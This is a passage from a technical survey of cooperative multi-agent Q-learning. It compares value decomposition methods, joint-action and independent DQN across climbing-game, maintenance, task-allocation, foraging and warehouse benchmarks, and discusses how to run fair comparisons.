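**QTRAN** trains an unrestricted joint value alongside the per-agent values, with extra loss terms that push them to agree on the best joint action. It can represent any joint value that satisfies the consistency condition, but Hu and colleagues report that such methods are often unstable or too complex in practice.

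**QPLEX** separates the value of the state from the advantage of each action, which is 0 for an agent's best action and negative for the others. It multiplies the advantages by positive weights that depend on the joint action, then adds them to the state value. In the climbing game, suppose the state value is 11 and each agent's advantages are 0 for a and −1 for b and c. A weight of 41 on agent 2's advantage gives 11 − 41 = −30 for (a, b), and weights of 2 for each agent give 11 − 2 − 2 = 7 for (b, b). QPLEX can represent the whole table exactly while each agent still prefers a. But the weights must be learned for the different joint actions, so rare combinations remain a problem.

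More elaborate mixing functions do not necessarily help. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses continued fractions to model interactions among any number of agents, with complexity that grows linearly with team size. But if the mixing function is monotonic in the agents' values, it still can't represent an agent whose ranking of actions depends on its partner's action.

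**Coordination graphs** add values for pairs of agents:

Q_tot(**a**) = Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The second sum runs over the pairs that the graph connects. Six agents with five actions each have 15 pairs, so a complete graph needs 375 pair values in addition to the 30 single ones. With two agents, the pair values are the joint-action table. Each agent's best action depends on its neighbours' choices, so agents can no longer choose separately. To find the maximum, they must either exchange messages or each run the same search on the same inputs.

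**Choosing actions one agent at a time**, as Aso-Mollar and Onaindia's supervisor does, also works with per-agent values. In the climbing game, agent 1 can value action a at 11 because agent 2 will see that choice before it acts. Flavin and Sen found that this approach performed best overall in their tests but took more computation. It also requires an order for the agents and a way for them to pass on their choices. The tasks were fully observable, and most had a single agent controlling several actions, so the results are little evidence about teams without communication.

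Even with a better team value, agents that choose their actions separately can't always coordinate. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five drones, exactly two of which must climb. If each drone climbs independently with the same probability, they succeed at most 34.6% of the time. Drones with different identifiers can avoid this, because the same two can always climb. The limit becomes serious when the right choice depends on something that only some of the drones have observed. The paper's method gives each agent a shared summary of the team's available actions before it chooses, which requires communication while the team is acting.

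### A factorised DQN for emergency responders

*Factorized Deep Q-Network for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Victim Tagging* (Cardei and Doryab, 2025) applies the sum to a task in which medical responders must find and tag every victim of a mass-casualty incident as quickly as possible. Each responder can select a victim, keep moving, tag or stay idle, which gives 23 actions when there are 20 victims. With five responders, the network needs 115 outputs, whereas a joint-action network would need about 6.4 million.

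The design differs from standard VDN in three ways:

- All responders share one input, a list of rough distances between responders and victims, what each responder is doing, and which victims have been selected or tagged. Two shared layers of 128 and 64 units process it, and a separate output head gives each responder's values. The responders therefore need global communication when they act.
- Masks set the value of impossible actions to minus infinity. A responder on its way to a victim, for example, can only keep moving.
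- If several responders select the same victim, a fixed rule keeps the one more likely to benefit, such as the closest, and makes the others idle for that step.

The last rule compensates for the sum's inability to represent how the value of one responder's choice depends on the other's. Suppose two responders choose between two equally distant victims, and the team earns 60 if they choose different ones and 30 if they choose the same one. A sum fitted to all four combinations predicts 45 for every combination, so it gives neither responder a reason to avoid the other's choice. The rule prevents both from going to the same victim, but the responder that loses the conflict wastes a step.

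The reward also encourages speed. Each responder loses 1 per step, and tagging a victim earns a bonus that starts at 30, falls by 0.5 every ten steps and rises by 10% for each victim already tagged. After 40 steps with five victims tagged, the bonus is 28 × 1.5 = 42. The reward does not directly penalise two responders for selecting the same victim. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, added such a penalty in a more general version of the task. The factorised DQN's rate of conflicting selections fell by 22%, while its task return changed by less than 0.4%.

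## Comparing the methods: known-optimum tests and larger benchmarks

Independent DQN, joint-action DQN and value decomposition each do well on some tasks and badly on others, so choosing between them requires experiments that run several methods on the same task. The results can easily mislead, since a method may come out ahead because it had better settings, a lucky random seed or more information than the others.

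### How to run a fair comparison

It helps to begin with a task small enough to solve exactly. In a one-step game, the optimum is the largest entry in the payoff table. In a small task where the agents see the full state, value iteration finds it. The tester stores one number V(s) for each state and repeats the update

V(s) ← max over **a** of [ R(s, **a**) + γ Σ T(s, **a**, s′) V(s′) ]

until the numbers stop changing. The sum runs over the possible next states. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 66 passes reduce it by a factor of 1,000. If the shelf that two robots carry can be in 49 places, each pass evaluates 49 × 25 = 1,225 combinations of state and joint action, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

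The tester can then report how far each learned policy falls short:

gap = (cost of the learned policy − cost of the optimal policy) / cost of the optimal policy

Comparing payoffs with the known optimum reveals failures that a ranking misses. If every method in a comparison settles on (b, b) in the climbing game, they all tie for first place, even though each earns 7 and the optimum is 11.

When agents see only part of the state, exact solutions are harder to find, but solvers for small problems can return a good policy and bounds on the best possible result. These solvers usually assume one controller that has everyone's observations. Agents that act only on their own observations may be unable to match it, so a gap between their results and the solver's can come from missing information, poor learning or both. To separate these causes, the tester can add a method that gives every agent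 all the observations but still lets each choose its own action. Random play and the best fixed joint action also belong in the comparison, because a trained network sometimes fails to beat them.

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the agents' exploration, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end with very different policies. If a method fails in one run out of five on average, the chance of seeing no failures is 33% with five runs, 11% with ten and 4% with fourteen. Differences in success rates between methods are harder to establish. If one method succeeds in ten runs out of ten and another in seven, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five between equally good methods. Thousands of test episodes can't replace extra seeds, because they only measure one trained team more precisely and don't show what the next training run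 would produce.

Performance also rises and falls during training, so the tester needs to decide in advance which version of the network to report. The best version shows what a method can reach, while the last shows what a user gets without any selection. A tester who picks the best version needs to score it again on new episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high by chance. For example, if eleven versions are equally good and each score is the average of 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 4.9 between episodes, the highest score will be about 0.8 too high on average.

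Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for each method on the same tasks, with the same number of training steps. Using identical settings for every method is a weaker standard, because a learning rate that suits a network with 5 outputs may not suit one with 25.

Finally, the tester should measure coordination directly. Cardei and colleagues do this for teams whose agents choose tasks. Suppose five agents choose at the same moment, and three pick task 1, one picks task 2 and one picks task 3. This counts as one conflict, since more than one agent picked task 1. Two agents idle for a step, and the team covers three tasks. If two agents had picked task 1, two task 2 and one task 3, there would be two conflicts but still two idle agents and three covered tasks. Dividing the counts by the number of decision moments makes long and short episodes comparable. The measures make sense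 only alongside the return, because agents that do nothing never conflict.

### Four methods in two grid tasks

Adams and colleagues compared independent DQN, joint-action DQN (their "set controller"), Friend-Q and Nash-Q on two grid tasks with two agents. In the warehouse task, on an 11 × 11 grid, the agents carried boxes from shelves in two opposite corners to the centre for a reward of 10 per box. After each delivery, the next box appeared in the other corner, so it helped to have one agent waiting there. The episode ended after four deliveries or 100 steps. In the synchronisation task, the agents had to reach opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid in the same step to receive a reward of 100. If one arrived alone, the episode ended with no reward.

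The table gives average rewards and standard deviations over test episodes, along with the average episode length.

| Method | Warehouse reward | Steps | Synchronisation reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent DQN | 8.8 ± 4.9 | 61 | 73.3 ± 23.3 | 5 |
| Joint-action DQN | 9.6 ± 3.8 | 59 | 71.5 ± 19.5 | 7 |
| Friend-Q | 0.82 ± 1.86 | 100 | 5.0 ± 20.6 | 21 |
| Nash-Q | 0.11 ± 0.92 | 100 | 0.29 ± 5.0 | 59 |

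The rewards are probably discounted. An episode that ends after 61 steps must contain four deliveries, worth 40 in total, but at a discount factor of 0.95 four evenly spaced deliveries are worth about 8. A synchronisation reward of 73 would therefore not mean that the agents succeeded 73% of the time. If failed episodes earn 0, the share of successful ones is at least m²/(m² + σ²), where m is the average reward and σ its standard deviation. This gives at least 91% for independent DQN and 93% for joint-action DQN. Both teams nearly always succeeded, and the independent agents scored slightly higher because they succeeded sooner. For Friend-Q and Nash-Q, the formula gives lower bounds of about 6% and 0.3%.

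Joint-action DQN converged in the warehouse after 1.7 million steps and independent DQN after 2.7 million. When Adams and colleagues rewarded only the agent that made the delivery, independent DQN converged after 2.1 million steps and scored 9.2. This result is plausible because one agent completes each delivery alone, so a shared reward also credits the partner's unrelated moves.

Friend-Q may have failed because its agents had separate networks, separate data and no common order for breaking ties. That would explain why its average Q-value in the warehouse was 7.5, close to independent DQN's 7.9, although it earned less than a tenth as much reward. Bab and Brafman's table-based agents, whose values stayed identical to one another, did far better on small grids.

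An earlier, easier version of the warehouse did not yet alternate the box positions, a planned change that Adams and colleagues expected to demand more coordination. On a poster reproduced in the paper's appendix, Friend-Q earned a reward of 12 in 25 steps, compared with 12 in 17 steps for joint-action DQN, 11 in 27 for independent DQN and less than 1 in 280 for random play. Nash-Q diverged after 2 million iterations. Friend-Q could therefore learn a useful policy when the agents had little need to match each other's choices.

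Different rules for choosing an equilibrium did not improve Nash-Q. Adams and colleagues tried four combinations of a rule for when there are several equilibria and a rule for when there are none. Synchronisation rewards ranged from 0.29 to 1.1, and even the best combination succeeded in only about 1% of episodes. The average Q-values were close to 0, so the networks had not learned the value of the states on the way to the corners, and a tie-breaking rule had no useful values to compare.

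Two other experiments changed the implementation instead of the method. In one, both independent agents sent their experience to a single network and copied its weights every 10,000 updates. The reward fell from 73.3 to 0.0. Adams and colleagues found no definite cause but suspected that learning from two mirrored records of each step harmed the network. In the other experiment, joint-action DQN processed the agents' positions in separate streams before combining them, and its reward fell from 71.5 to 6.5 even with almost three times the training. Either change affected the reward far more than the choice between independent and joint-action DQN did.

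The study does not report repeated training seeds, so its standard deviations describe the variation between episodes of one trained team. The warehouse difference of 0.8 between joint-action and independent DQN is about four standard errors over 1,000 episodes. The trained joint-action team was therefore better than the trained independent team, but another pair of training runs could reverse the order. The much larger gap between these methods and Friend-Q is less likely to be due to chance, but it could still come from the training settings. The learning rate of 0.01 was 10 to 33 times the rates Cardei and colleagues later selected for DQN variants.

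### The climbing game with thirty seeds

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) meets more of the requirements for a fair test. It compares nine methods, three of which learn Q-values: joint-action DQN with a Double DQN target, VDN and QMIX. The other six are actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy using a value estimate. Independent DQN was not tested.

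In the climbing game, the agents played 25 rounds per episode, so the best possible return was 275. The researchers trained each method for 2.5 million steps with 30 seeds. They scored every run at eleven points with exploration off and kept the best score. They excluded the score from before training, because an untrained network can pick the best joint action by chance. If all nine joint actions were equally likely at the start, about three of the thirty untrained teams would pick the best one.

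Joint-action DQN consistently reached 275. VDN reached at most 150, which is 6 per round. A few QMIX runs reached 275, but they were outliers. These results agree with the earlier analysis of relative overgeneralisation.

One of the actor-critic methods gives every agent the same information as a central controller but lets each choose its own action. It consistently earned 175, or 7 per round. The climbing game has no state to observe, so the extra information could not have helped. The result depended on whether the method could learn about the two actions as a pair.

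### Maintaining four components

The same study's main task is maintenance, for which a near-optimal reference is available. Four components wear out at different rates, and each can be undamaged, damaged or failed. One agent per component chooses at each step to do nothing, repair or inspect, which gives 81 joint actions. Repairs cost 50, 30, 80 and 90 and don't always succeed. Inspections are cheap but imperfect. The system works as long as at least k of the four components work, so it is a series system when k = 4 and a parallel system when k = 1. The team pays 750 times the probability of system failure.

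The inputs are beliefs, the probabilities that a component is in each condition given its history. Joint-action DQN received the beliefs for all four components, while a VDN or QMIX agent received only its own component's beliefs when it acted. The reference came from SARSOP, a solver for partially observable problems, which the researchers improved with a one-step look-ahead. They also optimised a simple rule that sets how often to inspect, how many components to inspect and what damage triggers a repair.

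The table gives the cost of the best of ten training runs, averaged over 100,000 simulated episodes, with the gap to the reference in brackets.

| Method | k = 1 (parallel) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 (series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal reference | 50.41 | 138.59 | 303.93 | 747.54 |
| Joint-action DQN | 50.81 (0.8%) | 141.70 (2.2%) | 312.61 (2.9%) | 750.20 (0.4%) |
| QMIX | 56.71 (12.5%) | 144.31 (4.1%) | 309.16 (1.7%) | 747.53 (0.0%) |
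| VDN | 58.18 (15.4%) | 148.93 (7.5%) | 309.25 (1.8%) | 746.64 (−0.1%) |
| Inspection rule | 70.19 (39.2%) | 159.32 (15.0%) | 358.51 (18.0%) | 913.03 (22.1%) |

VDN's negative gap is sampling error, since the 95% intervals in that column extend about 1.6 either way. The reference is also inexact, because SARSOP's bounds had not met after 48 hours, and the optimum for the parallel system could be as low as 43.67. The gaps in that column might therefore be larger than the table shows, but the order of the methods would not change.

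Value decomposition matched the reference in the series system but fell behind as the system gained spare components, as the two-component repair example had suggested. The near-optimal policy maintained the two components that were cheapest to repair and let the other two fail. Joint-action DQN learned to do the same.

These differences were consistent across individual runs. In the parallel system, the worst of the ten joint-action runs had a cost of 51.25, lower than that of the best QMIX run. But with k = 3, all ten QMIX runs beat the best joint-action run. A joint network can represent the better policy for k = 3, so it must have failed to learn it, and having 81 outputs evidently makes learning somewhat harder.

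Comparing only the best runs also makes the decomposition methods look better than they typically are. In the parallel system, the median run had a cost of 51.1 for joint-action DQN, 60.3 for QMIX and 60.7 for VDN. A user who trains once should therefore expect a cost about 20% above the optimum with QMIX or VDN, and about 1% above it with joint-action DQN.

Some of the gap might be unavoidable, since QMIX agents see only their own component when they act. An actor-critic method whose agents had equally restricted observations, but learned with a central value estimate, had a best run that cost 53.58, a gap of only 6.3%. Two of these agents had learned to repair every five steps, one starting at step 4 and the other at step 7, so their repairs never coincided, although neither could see the time or the other's component. At least about half of QMIX's 12.5% gap must therefore come from how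 it learned rather than from what its agents could observe.

Full information alone did not close the gap either. In the parallel system, the method whose agents saw everything but chose actions separately had a cost of 53.83, a gap of 6.8%, and its best run maintained only one component.

The researchers repeated the experiments with two and three components, without the fixed charge for sending out a crew, and with half the failure penalty, and found the same trend each time. They also checked QMIX against an independent software library. However, they tuned every method on the k = 3 system, so VDN and QMIX might do better in the parallel system if tuned on it. The exploration schedule and the replay buffer would be the first settings to vary, since both could change the outcome in the repair example.

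The closest substitute for independent DQN was an independent actor-critic method that learned from replayed data. In the parallel system, two of its ten runs had costs of about 222, more than four times the reference, while the other eight had costs between 57.90 and 68.45. A test with five seeds could easily have missed both failures. These results suggest independent DQN would be risky here, but it learns differently and might behave better.

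### An earlier maintenance study without a known optimum

*Assessing the Optimality of Decentralized Inspection and Maintenance Policies* (Bhustali and Andriotis, 2025) tests seven actor-critic methods on a five-component system, with ten seeds per method. It includes no Q-learning method, so it doesn't fill the gap left by independent DQN, but it does show what a comparison loses without a near-optimal reference.

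When three of the five components had to work, the best run of the joint method cost 1,686. Agents that shared a policy network and saw only their own components reached 1,578. A controller that sees everything can do at least as well as such agents, so the joint method had missed a better policy. Bhustali and Andriotis attribute this to the difficulty of exploring a large space of states and joint actions. The shortfall showed up only because another method found a cheaper policy.

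When one working component was enough, the same shared-policy method had the best single result of all, 286, but its average over ten seeds was 13,311, with a 95% margin of 1,326. The joint method's best result was 366 and its average was 372, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which figure is used. The shared-policy method's two figures can't describe the same ten policies, because one result of 286 would make the margin much wider. The average probably comes from a different point in training, such as the final policy.

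Bhustali and Andriotis also gave the decentralised methods replay buffers of 10,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the central ones, because decentralised agents were often unstable with large buffers. That instability is consistent with the problem of stale replay data. It also shows why methods tuned with equal care should not have to use the same settings.

### Dividing tasks among agents

Cardei and colleagues (2026) tested more Q-learning methods than the maintenance researchers did, including independent DQN. Their test environment generalises the victim-tagging task and keeps its rule for settling conflicts. All agents see the full state, so the methods differ only in how they learn and choose actions.

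Cardei and colleagues ran nine configurations with five seeds each. They tuned the value-based methods equally but over a narrow range, trying two learning rates and two exploration schedules for each method on up to three problem sizes. They then used the best settings for similar configurations. The table shows the average return and the number of agents forced to idle per decision moment in three configurations.

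| Method | 3 agents, 12 tasks: return | Idle | 5 agents, 12 tasks: return | Idle | 9 agents, 25 tasks: return | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-action DQN | 504.2 | 0.13 | not run | – | not run | – |
| Factorised DQN | 499.7 | 0.15 | 503.7 | 0.30 | 909.5 | 0.27 |
| VDN | 499.1 | 0.17 | 501.3 | 0.25 | 909.1 | 0.36 |
| QMIX | 502.1 | 0.15 | 500.1 | 0.28 | 899.7 | 0.37 |
| QTRAN | 495.9 | 0.24 | 492.7 | 0.41 | 888.7 | 0.47 |
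| Independent DQN | 496.3 | 0.27 | 487.8 | 0.53 | 872.2 | 0.62 |

Independent DQN's return was only 2% to 4% below the best in each column, but its agents idled about twice as often. The agents have to spread out across tasks, and an independent learner can't tell which tasks its partners are about to choose. QTRAN's extra flexibility did not help here.

On the largest maps, the methods earned almost the same return. With five agents and 100 tasks, independent DQN returned 6,106 and factorised DQN 6,075, a difference within the noise. Independent agents still idled 0.154 times per decision moment, compared with 0.027 for factorised DQN. Travel takes up most of the time on such a map, so a wasted step barely affects the return. Wasted steps could still matter in use if conflicts between agents cause problems that the reward doesn't count.

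Cardei and colleagues compared every pair of methods in every configuration. In 121 of the 276 pairs, the returns differed by at most 1%. In 38 of those, one method forced agents to idle at least twice as often as the other, and in nine, at least one of the two interference measures differed by a factor of five or more.

#### What the joint network cost

Joint-action DQN was competitive in every test that included it. With three agents and 12 tasks, it had the highest return of any Q-learning method. An actor-critic method reached 513.2, however, so joint-action DQN was at least 1.8% below the best possible return.

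Training speed limited the joint network. Each agent has three basic actions plus one for each task, so three agents have 9³ = 729 joint actions with six tasks and 15³ = 3,375 with twelve. On the same map, going from six tasks to twelve cut the joint network's training speed from 327 to 164 steps per second, while factorised DQN's speed stayed at about 700. Five agents with twelve tasks would need 759,375 outputs, and Cardei and colleagues found the joint network infeasible beyond the first three configurations. Masking invalid actions narrows the agents' choices but does not shrink the output layer.

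#### Adding a penalty for conflicts

In the configuration with five agents and twelve tasks, Cardei and colleagues subtracted 1 from the training reward for every agent that lost a conflict. This penalty cut the conflict rate by 22% for factorised DQN, to 0.08, by 12% for QMIX, to 0.12, and by only 4% for independent DQN, to 0.23. The returns of all three methods barely changed.

A penalty is therefore a weak remedy for conflicts between independent learners. It gives an agent a reason to avoid them, but the agent can do so only if it can predict which tasks its partners will take.

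The conflict figures also depend on how conflicts are defined. In the runs without a penalty, factorised and independent DQN both had 0.26 conflicts per decision moment in this configuration. The independent agents still idled much more often, because more of them crowded onto the same task, and a crowded task counts as one conflict however many agents choose it. The number of idle agents is therefore a better measure of the harm conflicts do.

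### Foraging and warehouse benchmarks

Researchers test cooperative learning on a few standard tasks, partly thanks to Papoudakis, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht. Their 2021 paper, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared independent and centrally trained methods on varied tasks. Researchers still use their software library, EPyMARL. Cardei and colleagues trained their actor-critic methods with it, and the maintenance researchers used it to check their own code and followed the 2021 paper's evaluation protocol.

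Level-based foraging is one of the standard tasks. Agents collect a food item by standing next to it and loading it at the same time, which works only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Cardei and colleagues ran independent DQN and QMIX, but not VDN, on four versions of the task with five seeds. A return of 1 means that the agents collected all the food. The failure columns give the share of loading attempts in which the agents' combined levels were too low.

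| Version | Independent DQN: return | QMIX: return | Independent DQN: failed loads | QMIX: failed loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, full view | 0.994 ± 0.011 | 0.442 ± 0.242 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2 agents, partial view | 0.990 ± 0.012 | 0.593 ± 0.162 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 3 agents, full view | 0.303 ± 0.093 | 0.033 ± 0.015 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 3 agents, partial view | 0.625 ± 0.055 | 0.239 ± 0.045 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

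Independent DQN beat QMIX in every version, and with two agents it collected nearly everything. This reverses the order from the task-allocation tests. The reason may be that a failed load mainly wastes time, whereas a mismatch in the climbing game carries a penalty of 30. Relative overgeneralisation is less of a problem without heavy penalties. Independent DQN also did well in the synchronisation task, where agents had to arrive together but a failure earned 0 instead of a penalty.

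QMIX's poor results may also reflect its settings. Cardei and colleagues tuned the value-based methods on task allocation and describe no separate tuning for foraging. The tasks were solvable, since a centrally trained actor-critic method scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on all four versions. Both Q-learning methods fell well short of that with three agents. They did better with a partial view than with a full one.

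With three agents and a full view, QMIX's agents collected only 0.16 of three food items per episode. Their failed-load rate may look good only because they rarely tried to load.

Results on the Robotic Warehouse, in which robots fetch requested shelves and share narrow aisles, can depend heavily on training settings. Rewards are rare because a robot earns nothing until it completes a delivery. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, a student course project, Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025) found that QMIX learned nothing in 2 million steps with default settings. QMIX reached a return of 3.25 with two robots after they lowered exploration over 5 million steps instead of 50,000, raised the replay buffer from 5,000 to 200,000 and the batch size from 32 to 256, and trained for 20 million steps. They credit the longer exploration, but they changed all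 of these settings at once, so their results don't show which change mattered most.

Allman and colleagues' comparison with independent learning is weaker. They report that QMIX did 8.5 times as well as IPPO, an independent policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, but their IPPO had trained for only 5 million steps. Cardei and colleagues trained IPPO on the same two-robot layout for 40 million steps and got an average return of 2.7, with a wide margin of 1.7. Much of QMIX's reported advantage could therefore come from unequal training. Allman and colleagues also found lower returns with four and six robots, 2.10 and 1.45, but those tests used larger warehouses, so team size may not be the cause.

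### Task conditions and results

The next table lists task conditions and the methods that did well or badly under each. None of these comparisons included Foe-Q or a learner that models its partner. The evidence column gives the number of training seeds, because one trained team per method is much weaker evidence than ten.

| Task condition | Did well | Did badly | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalties surround the best joint action | Joint-action DQN | VDN; QMIX in most runs | Climbing game, 30 seeds, known optimum |
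| One agent's work can replace another's, with 81 joint actions | Joint-action DQN, within 1% of the reference | QMIX and VDN, about 20% above it in the median run | Parallel maintenance, 10 seeds, near-optimal reference |
| Every agent must do its part | Joint-action DQN, QMIX and VDN | None of the three | Series maintenance, 10 seeds, near-optimal reference |
| Agents must spread out over tasks and all see the full state | Factorised DQN, VDN and QMIX; joint-action DQN with three agents | Independent DQN, with about twice the idling but only 2–4% less return | Task allocation, 5 seeds |
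| Hundreds of thousands of joint actions | Factorised DQN, VDN and QMIX | Joint-action DQN, which was infeasible to train | Task allocation, 5 seeds |
| Two agents must act together, and a failure brings no heavy penalty | Independent DQN; joint-action DQN in synchronisation | QMIX in foraging, perhaps for lack of tuning; Friend-Q and Nash-Q in synchronisation | Foraging, 5 seeds; synchronisation, no repeated seeds reported |
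| Three agents must combine their levels to collect food | Neither Q-learning method; a centrally trained actor-critic method succeeded | QMIX, and to a lesser extent independent DQN | Foraging, 5 seeds |
| Agents take turns at deliveries from opposite corners | Joint-action DQN and independent DQN | Friend-Q and Nash-Q | Warehouse grid, no repeated seeds reported |
| Agents have little need to match each other's choices | Joint-action DQN, independent DQN and Friend-Q | Nash-Q, which diverged | Easier warehouse grid, no repeated seeds reported |
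| Rewards are rare | QMIX with long exploration and training | QMIX with default settings | Robotic Warehouse, student project |
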